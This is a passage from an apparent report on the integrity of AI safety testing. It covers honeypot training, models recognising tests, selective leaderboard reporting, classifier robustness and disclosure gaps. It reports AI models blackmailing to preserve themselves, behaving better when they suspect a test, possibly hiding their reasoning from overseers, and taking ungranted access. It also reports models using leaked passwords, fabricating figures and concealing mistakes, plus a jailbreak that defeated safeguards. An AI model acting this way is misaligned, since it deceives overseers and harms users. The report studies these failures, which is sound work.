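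| Training data | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, well-reasoned responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

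The test-like training almost eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots but did not reduce it in Anthropic's automated audits, which the researchers had kept out of the training. In these audits, one AI model plays users, invents situations and probes another model for bad behaviour. The researchers call such training risky because it weakens "our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

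The dataset in the last row is very different from the honeypots. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Training on it matched the best honeypot result with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it had the best overall score of those compared in an older version of the audit.

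Using training data unlike the test was not enough by itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and when the researchers left out that step, the honeypot rate was 19%. The two datasets therefore differ both in subject and in how the researchers prepared the responses, and the experiment does not fully separate the effects of these differences. Whatever the explanation, both datasets lowered the honeypot rate to about 1%, and only the audit showed that one had improved the model more broadly.

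This is one company's research on its own smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests and audits cover a limited set of failures, so good results do not rule out other harmful behaviour.

### What Anthropic disclosed at release

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only models Anthropic has released that were trained on test-like scenarios of this kind. Both came out in autumn 2025.

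In the system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model acted deceptively twice across about 52,000 prompts from the company's expanded blackmail suite. Anthropic cautioned that the model often suspected it was being tested, which made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. The passage does not mention that the model had been trained on similar scenarios.

Seventeen pages later, in a list of datasets for a study of the model's internal workings, Anthropic discloses that a separate set of "synthetic honeypots" came from "a distribution very similar to ones we used in training". The card also recounts a remark from training in which the model guessed that it was being tested on whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve itself. A careful reader could have connected these clues, but someone who looked up the blackmail result would probably have missed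 them.

Other results in the card were more informative. Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on overall misbehaviour in the automated audits. That improvement probably came from other changes, since test-like training did not help with audits in the later experiments. The UK's AISI found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4, although AISI based its tests partly on Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

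In 2026 Kutasov and colleagues reported that in situations very unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate had made it look better than it was.

Anthropic was more cautious with Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* withholds the full blackmail results because the model so often recognized the tests, though it mentions "an almost perfect rate of desirable behavior". Anthropic reasoned that a good result offered little reassurance, although a bad one would have been worrying. The card's alignment section gives test recognition as the reason for distrusting the score and does not mention the training.

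None of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It disclosed the similar training in one place, warned readers about the result in another, and later published the evidence that the training had not generalized. The public record does not show whether the people who wrote up the blackmail result in 2025 already knew that.

### Keeping some tests out of training

By April 2026 Anthropic had published rules meant to prevent this kind of overfitting. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a version of the standard machine learning practice of dividing data into training, validation and test sets.

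Suppose an audit catches a model deleting files it should have kept. Under Anthropic's method, engineers first look for the cause. They then build a small, fixed validation set that recreates the deletions and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a different source and do not copy the validation set. The audit serves as the test set, so nobody trains the model on it or uses it to adjust a fix.

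Anthropic says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training Mythos Preview, and that it used canary strings to keep public tests out of the training data. It also leaves some faults uncorrected. For example, some models report a user's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked, and Anthropic chose not to train this away because it had not studied the cause closely enough for a principled fix.

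Staff trying out early versions of Mythos Preview saw it take access it had not been given and use destructive workarounds. Anthropic added training tasks that penalized this behaviour. It says it designed the tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not check them against any evaluation during development. It admits that errors in its training tasks may also have contributed to the behaviour.

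Anthropic admits another error in the report. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something bad. If training rewards a model partly for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and hide the rest. Anthropic says it avoids this, but a technical fault gave the software that assigns rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in one stage of Mythos Preview's training. The fault also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

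Anthropic concludes that the risk of overfitting to its alignment tests is low. Outsiders cannot fully check this, partly because the company redacted some of the section to protect intellectual property. Anthropic also presents its fix for blackmail as a success for the method, saying that the fix took months and used data very unlike the test. That description fits the later models, but it omits the narrower training of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Kutasov and colleagues disclosed a month later.

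### Testing until the model passes

Repeated tuning can inflate a safety score just as it inflates a benchmark score. In 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this objection to Anthropic's assessment of its Claude 4 models. If a company tests many versions during training, uses the results to guide further training and releases a version once it passes most of the tests, the released model is bound to do well on them, so its results are much weaker evidence that it is safe. The model may have learned to behave well only in the situations that the tests cover, or it may be a lucky version that would fail other tests of the same kind. A deceptive model that behaved well to get released would also pass.

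Suppose an audit catches a certain fault 80% of the time, so a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer makes five versions without fixing the fault and audits each one, the chance that at least one passes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵, assuming the results are independent). The company could then sincerely report that its final model passed.

Anthropic researchers replied that they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave rather than rerunning a fixed list of tests. One conceded that this approach has a similar problem, because a company can keep adjusting a model until its best testers stop finding faults. The same researcher said that Anthropic had not directly tried to fix the blackmail in Claude 4, because it did not understand the cause and could only have trained the model on similar scenarios, which it considered too narrow a fix. Later that year, Anthropic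 released Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on such scenarios.

According to the 2026 report, engineers tune their fixes on the small validation test and not on the audits or monitoring, so they cannot try hundreds of adjustments until an audit score happens to improve. They are also supposed to explain the fault before trying to fix it, which should rule out many fixes that work only by luck.

This reduces the selection problem but does not remove it. Engineers still learn from the audit which faults to work on, and if the next version fails, they will presumably try again. nostalgebraist saw the same problem with the obvious remedy, a final test that nobody looks at until the end. If a model fails that test and the company tries to fix the model, the test has begun to guide training too. A company could at least report how many versions it audited, since passing on the first attempt is better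 evidence than passing on the fifth. Anthropic's section on overfitting does not include this number.

### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar requests

Many AI services also use a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests and blocks the harmful ones. Companies publish classifiers that anyone can download, so outsiders can test them on requests their developers have never seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table shows the share of prompts that each of four classifiers judged correctly. The last column is an estimate from Young's figures, explained below.

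| Classifier | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

Alibaba's classifier scored highest on the public prompts but did worse than IBM's on the new ones. IBM's had the smallest drop of any classifier Young lists, but it was right only about half the time on either set, no better than chance.

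Young suspects that some classifiers had overfit to the public collections, but concedes that the study cannot prove contamination. The new prompts were also harder, because they tend to hide the harm behind a plausible business or research purpose, while many of the public ones ask for it openly. Young wrote the new prompts and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to get past the classifiers. With only 145 new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

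The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts. By Young's counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that lets almost everything through will do well on harmless prompts, so it will score higher on the public set even if it has learned nothing from it. Meta's classifier passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of the harmful ones. If those rates were the same on both sets, the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set would alone lower its score by about 24 points, nearly the whole drop.

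The same calculation explains only about 3 of the 57 points that Alibaba's classifier lost. The rest must come from harder prompts, overfitting, or both. Separating these causes would require new prompts as blunt as the public ones, similar to the new arithmetic problems in GSM1k. If Alibaba's classifier still scored about 90% on these, harder prompts would be the main cause of the drop.

### Models that recognize a test

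Holding a test out of training works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness undermines this, because a model may recognize a scenario as a test even if it never saw that scenario in training.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. In results that Anthropic reproduced in its system card, AISI found that an early version did so 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research counted unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. The two organizations used different scenarios, so their rates cannot be compared with each other. When AISI directly asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, it did no better than its predecessors, so it seems only to have become more willing to raise the possibility of a test.

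Training that resembles the tests may be one cause. Anthropic did not fully understand where the behaviour came from, but expected it to be related to the wider range of safety training, which covered behaviours similar to some of those tested. A model trained on thousands of contrived scenarios that tempt it to misbehave might well learn to recognise such scenarios as tests.

Models usually behave well when they say that they are being tested, but a model can also recognize a test without saying so. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as "this content is fake", and suppress them while the model works. To test for unspoken recognition in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed 14 such patterns, one at a time, on 100 synthetic honeypot scenarios that closely resembled the training data.

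Normally the model's responses mentioned the test in more than 80% of these scenarios, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the patterns did not change its behaviour, but suppressing others made it misbehave, in the worst case in 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen patterns produced no misbehaviour, so disruption alone does not explain the result. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, so in the worst case suppression removed most of the new model's apparent improvement on this test.

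On other tests, most of the improvement remained. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in the research sabotage scenarios, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in the financial crime scenarios. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests accounted for only part of the improvement. The method is imprecise, since suppressing a pattern may also weaken a model's reasoning or its ability to tell right from wrong.

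More realistic tests are another way to check. Anthropic added a filter to its audits that rejected obviously artificial messages, which reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misbehaviour by about 5%. The effect was small, though even with the filter, Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 9% of audit transcripts.

Later models have continued to recognize tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found "only modest behavioral effects". *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8 also mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, although results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing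 tool, suggested the opposite. Counting such remarks is a poor way to track the problem, because a model trained to stop making them could still recognize tests.

### A defeat device that nobody designed

A model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them resembles Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly only when their software detected a laboratory.

But the evidence from Sonnet 4.5 points to something weaker than Volkswagen's defeat device. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested had no effect on some tests, and even in the worst case the model did no worse than its predecessor. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind a model of its principles, as drivers may check their speed when they notice a police car.

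Volkswagen's engineers wrote their program deliberately, whereas nobody at Anthropic is known to have intended to make a model behave differently in tests. The tendency emerged from training, and the company found it by examining the finished model and earlier versions.

The developer still bears responsibility, because it chose the training data, it decides whether to release the model, and only its own staff can easily inspect the model's internals. But since nobody designed the switch, a charge of cheating would have to rest on what the developer did after it had reason to suspect that the switch existed.

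Disclosure counts strongly in a developer's favour, as it does for carmakers that relax their emissions controls. Anthropic disclosed that Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its tests, and published experiments suggesting that this recognition had improved some of its results. Anthropic did not examine Haiku 4.5's internals in the same way, saying it preferred to spend that effort on its most capable models. It disclosed this too, and withheld the scores it did not trust.

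Suppose the nerve-agent model gives 16 harmful answers, under the limit of 20, but gives 34 when an engineer suppresses its awareness that it is being tested. If the director then publishes only the 16, that is organizational cheating, even though nobody wrote code to detect the test. If the director instead guesses the result in advance and forbids the experiment, that is wilful blindness. If the engineer never thinks of the experiment, the company publishes the 16 in good faith.

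## Special test versions and selective reporting

A company can also test something better than the product it sells. Celotex, a British insulation maker, wanted to sell its RS5000 foam boards for buildings more than 18 metres tall. One way to qualify was a large fire test, in which engineers build a wall several metres high, light a fire at the bottom and record how fast the heat climbs. Celotex's first wall failed. For the second, in May 2014, it added fire-resistant boards where they would help most, and the wall passed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) found that Celotex then dishonestly used this test to market the insulation without mentioning the added boards.

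A Celotex manager, Jonathan Roper, told the inquiry that he had helped manipulate the test. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally, dishonestly secured certificate*, he also accepted that the company had been "intentional, deliberate and dishonest" in obtaining an official-looking certificate stating that the product suited tall buildings. Celotex gave the certificate to the subcontractor that bought the insulation for Grenfell Tower, and the official who approved the building work had seen it. A fire at the tower killed 72 people in 2017. The inquiry blamed the speed of the fire mainly on another company's cladding panels, so the deaths cannot be attributed to the Celotex test alone.

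The laboratory's measurements were correct, but they described a wall that customers had no reason to build.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the announcement credited it to "an experimental chat version" rather than the released model. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first took it to be the released model's score before noticing the difference.

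LMArena did not forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not told voters that the model they were judging differed from the one they could download. In an 8 April statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules and added the released version to the leaderboard.

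The released version came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reports that Meta admitted it had optimized the first version "for conversationality".

Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI group, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. His denial did not address the special version.

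In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 90 on conversation and 70 on maths, and another scores 70 and 90. A company that takes each score from the better version can report 90 on both, although no model available to customers achieves that.

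Meta has admitted only that the leaderboard score came from a customized model. LeCun's broader claim is credible because of his position, but he also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements over strategy. If he is right, this was organizational cheating on capability scores. None of these statements concerns Llama 4's safety results.

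### Why the best of many tries looks too good

Like repeated tuning, testing many versions and publishing the best result can inflate a score through luck, even if the developer doesn't customize any version for the test. Suppose a developer enters several versions that each have a true score of 1,400 on a leaderboard, and luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 1,406 with two versions, 1,415 with ten, and 1,420 with 27.

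A developer can select results the same way on a safety test by keeping the lowest score. In the nerve-agent example, suppose every version has a 15% chance of giving usable help with each of the 200 requests, so each version averages 30 harmful answers.

| Versions tested | Highest leaderboard score, on average | Lowest harmful count, on average | Chance that at least one version gets 20 or fewer |
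|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 30 | 3% |
| 2 | 1,406 | 27 | 5% |
| 5 | 1,412 | 24 | 12% |
| 10 | 1,415 | 22 | 23% |
| 27 | 1,420 | 20 | 50% |

With 27 versions, the developer has an even chance of finding one that passes, although none of them is any safer than the others.

In practice, versions do differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly good engineering. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten versions will look about 22 points better than average, and about half of that lead will be real. Retesting the chosen version on new questions or with new voters would, on average, remove the other half.

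Versions of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer that picks the best one benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions may be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. If a developer tested only one version, a lead of 1.6 standard errors over a rival is statistically significant. After 5 independent tries, the lead would have to be about 2.3 standard errors, and after 19, about 2.8. Readers can't make this correction unless the developer reveals how many versions it tested.

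Many leads are too small to be statistically significant. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were not significant, even assuming that each developer had tested only one version.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test many versions of a model on LMArena and select the best, without having to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release. The study used data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta's were all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release.

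Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they ran their own test. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But a developer allowed to choose could publish only the 1,069. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

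Private testing also gives developers data they can use for training, because each version on the site collects voters' questions. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% LMArena data, its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says the training result does not apply to its human votes because the result comes from Arena-Hard, which has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. It also says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that such testing is open to every developer, including Cohere, the AI company where several of the researchers worked. Singh and colleagues disclosed this connection.

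The two sides also disagree about how much selection raises a score. The paper reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such numbers depend on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would let a model win about 51.6% of votes against an equal. Given the margin of error in the identical-copies experiment, the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 20 points. Neither gain could plausibly explain Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd place, so the customization probably mattered much more than luck.

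LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes correct for a lucky score, but not for a model designed to please voters. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the ones that scored poorly.

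### Which version a safety score describes

Using a special version in a safety test can be good practice. Anthropic removed protections when it tested a helpful-only model on biology, whereas Celotex added protection before its test.

Publishing test results only for versions with safeguards makes a model look safer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns against this because users may find a way around the safeguards after release.

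Tests of safeguards should use the version that customers get. Readers need to know which version produced each score and how it differs from the one customers get. Meta prepared a special model for LMArena's voters, but there is no documented case of an AI developer doing so to pass a safety test.

### What developers publish

Developers differ greatly in how much they test and report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available by June 2026. The table gives the grades. "Risk assessment" covers the quality of dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, and "information sharing" covers openness more generally, including incident reports.

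| Developer | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D− | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | No |

The grades are the experts' judgements, and a poor one may reflect weak testing, silence about testing, or both.

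According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading AI developers publish results on standard capability benchmarks, but they report less consistently on responsible-AI benchmarks. AI News reports that most entries in the index's table of responsible-AI results are blank, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two of the benchmarks. Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because developers often rely on their own safety tests, but customers can't use one company's private test to compare it with another company.

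Reporting is thinner for products other than chatbots. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a check of 14 popular image and video generators for information about child safety. Several, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public card, and among those that did, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety. Another survey covered 30 AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as browsing the web, and found that only four had their own system cards, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The developers of these products may have tested them without publishing the results.

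Openness does not seem to be improving steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and new companies may explain part of the fall, but Meta's score also halved and OpenAI's dropped by 14 points. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not rule out contamination.

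Customers don't seem to treat a missing safety result as a bad one, so a developer may gain by leaving a bad result out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About a quarter of them had no safety-specific information, and many others had only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The researchers measured documentation by counting keywords, which is crude, but they found no sign that users avoid models whose developers say little about safety.

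### Late and missing reports

In spring and summer 2025, three leading developers released models without a safety report.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March. It called the release experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared in April, but the more detailed report, with results on chemical and biological risks, is dated 27 June, three months after the public began using the model.

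OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not among the most capable, or "frontier", models. The following month it put some of the model's safety scores on a web page.

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card, and researchers at rival companies criticized it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

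Google and OpenAI argued reasonably that a model weaker than one already tested probably adds little risk, and that a limited trial may not need a full report. But each company chose the label that exempted its own model, and many people may be able to use an "experimental" model.

All three have since published cards for later models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes detailed safety sections for Google's Gemini 3 and extensive ones for OpenAI's GPT-5, and also covers xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1. OpenAI published a card for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that xAI's dangerous-capability tests had "gaping holes", including a lack of results on whether its models could do AI research.

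### Whether the results support the conclusion

A report can contain many scores without explaining why they mean that a model is safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available, but none specified what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities.

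Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Still, readers who saw only Google's chart would have learned that the model had improved somewhat, but not that it could match specialists.

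The format of a test can affect whether it shows a difference between two models. In OpenAI's report on o3, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test where the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The scores in OpenAI's report therefore did not show an increase in a dangerous ability. OpenAI's choice of format is not evidence of concealment, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out.

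In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why results that often looked strong indicated safety. Part of the difficulty is that many tests are automatically graded questions, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Results on such tests are easy to compare, but models soon reach the top scores, and it is uncertain what a high score implies about a real attack.

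In a wider sample, safety claims also had weaker support than other claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in 92 model cards and test reports. About 38% of all the claims were well supported, compared with 26% of the safety claims.

These problems have continued in newer reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside reviewers concluded Anthropic had understated how seriously safety had worsened in some respects. They found similar limitations in OpenAI's and Google's system cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than either company.

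### Bad news that developers published

Developers also publish results that make them look bad, which is hard to explain if they are simply concealing problems. Later in 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to concede that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. The companies could no longer defend a release by saying the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and had to argue that their safeguards would work.

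*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes six incidents in unreleased models or training runs that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model, asked about company earnings, searched public code for leaked passwords to data services and used one it found. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Some unreleased models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so they could cite it as a source. OpenAI could probably have kept all this private, since no customer had used the models.

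OpenAI also published rules for how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, its term for AI systems failing to follow human values and safety goals. It argued that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves", and set up a public page for the reports. Setting the rules in advance should make it harder for the company to base each disclosure decision on how embarrassing the incident is.

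But OpenAI's own staff still look for the incidents and decide which ones fall under the rules. The six reports show that OpenAI is willing to publish damaging information, but they could be nearly all the serious cases or a small share of them. California has since alleged that OpenAI left incidents undisclosed. A company may also benefit from admitting some faults, because readers then trust its other results more.

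### Reasons for withholding results

Some secrecy protects the public. A full transcript of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent would help people make one, and a detailed list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would help people repeat them. Publishing test questions also risks contaminating future models' training data. A developer may also have contracts that protect outside testers' material, or training methods that it doesn't want competitors to copy.

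Most of these reasons justify leaving out details rather than whole results. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with the dangerous parts removed. Under the STREAM standard, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still get credit for it if an outside organization has seen the detail and vouches for it.

Security is a poor reason to withhold other details. An attacker learns nothing useful from how many versions a developer tested, how many times it ran each test, or whether it released the version it tested. Experts' average score on a published test is not secret either. In the nerve-agent example, the developer could safely disclose that its count of 16 was the best of five and that it released a different version. Those two facts would affect a reader's judgment of the result far more than the text of the 200 requests would.

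Longer reports are not necessarily more honest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. A developer could give readers a better check by publishing, before testing starts, a list of the tests it plans to run and the model versions it will use. Readers could then compare the list with the system card and ask about any missing results.

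## Shortened testing and reinterpreted thresholds

A hurried test can make a product look safer than it is, even if the company publishes every result, because testers with less time find fewer faults. If they still find too many, the company can relax the threshold or interpret its own rule so that the product passes.

### Daihatsu's launch dates

Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests. It then commissioned an independent committee to look for other cases. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), the committee found 174 more irregularities in 25 kinds of test, involving 64 models and three engines. Daihatsu suspended all vehicle shipments in Japan and abroad, as FOX 2 Detroit's *Toyota's small car unit Daihatsu suspending vehicle shipments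 over safety cheating scandal* (2023) reported.

The oldest case dated from 1989, but Fortune (2023) notes that the problems became more common from 2014. The committee blamed management for pushing short development times, according to Top Gear Philippines. Certification tests come near the end of a car's development, so earlier delays leave less time for them. A failed crash test can mean redesigning a part and crashing another car, and a fixed launch date leaves no time for that. In some side-impact tests, staff set off the airbags with a timer, although customers' cars would rely on sensors.

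The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, said people at the manufacturing sites were under so much pressure that they "couldn't report issues further up the chain of command" (CarSifu, *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*). He criticized senior managers for being too distant from the work, which is less serious than ordering the fraud. The fraud was still organizational cheating, because the staff who falsified the tests knew what they were doing.

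Toyota said it knew of no accidents linked to the irregularities. Many of the cars may well have been safe, but a test that set off the airbag with a timer could not show whether the sensors would have fired it in time.

### What a short test misses

AI testers who run out of time can miss rare failures without falsifying anything. Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission in one of every 1,000 long tasks. If testers run *n* independent tasks, their chance of seeing at least one deletion is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table gives the chance of catching failures that occur at different rates.

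| True failure rate | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a model deletes files without permission in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If each task takes two hours and they can run 50 at once, that is five days' work. With only two days they can run 1,200 trials, and they have a 30% chance of seeing no deletions at all. They could then truthfully report that they found none. If customers ran a million such tasks a day, the model would delete files about 1,000 times daily.

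Extra attempts also matter when a model's behaviour varies from one try to the next. In the nerve-agent example, suppose the model gives usable help with 12 of the 200 requests every time, and with another 18 about three times in ten. Testers who try each request ten times will find nearly all 30, but those who try each request once will find about 17 (12 + 0.3 × 18), and the model will pass.

A test of OpenAI's safeguards suggests how large this effect can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI spent about ten hours developing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with 200 tries at each request. If all the requests were equally difficult, its success rate would be about 0.75% per try. They probably weren't, so the average rate was probably higher. A tester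 who tried each request once might have concluded that the safeguards were strong.

Time also limits how well testers can draw out a dangerous ability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI is supposed to test a model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software available and in a version that rarely refuses, which takes work to set up. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, allowed it up to 1,000 turns per hacking challenge and restarted it when it stopped without a solution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours, so a tester with only an afternoon would have underestimated it.

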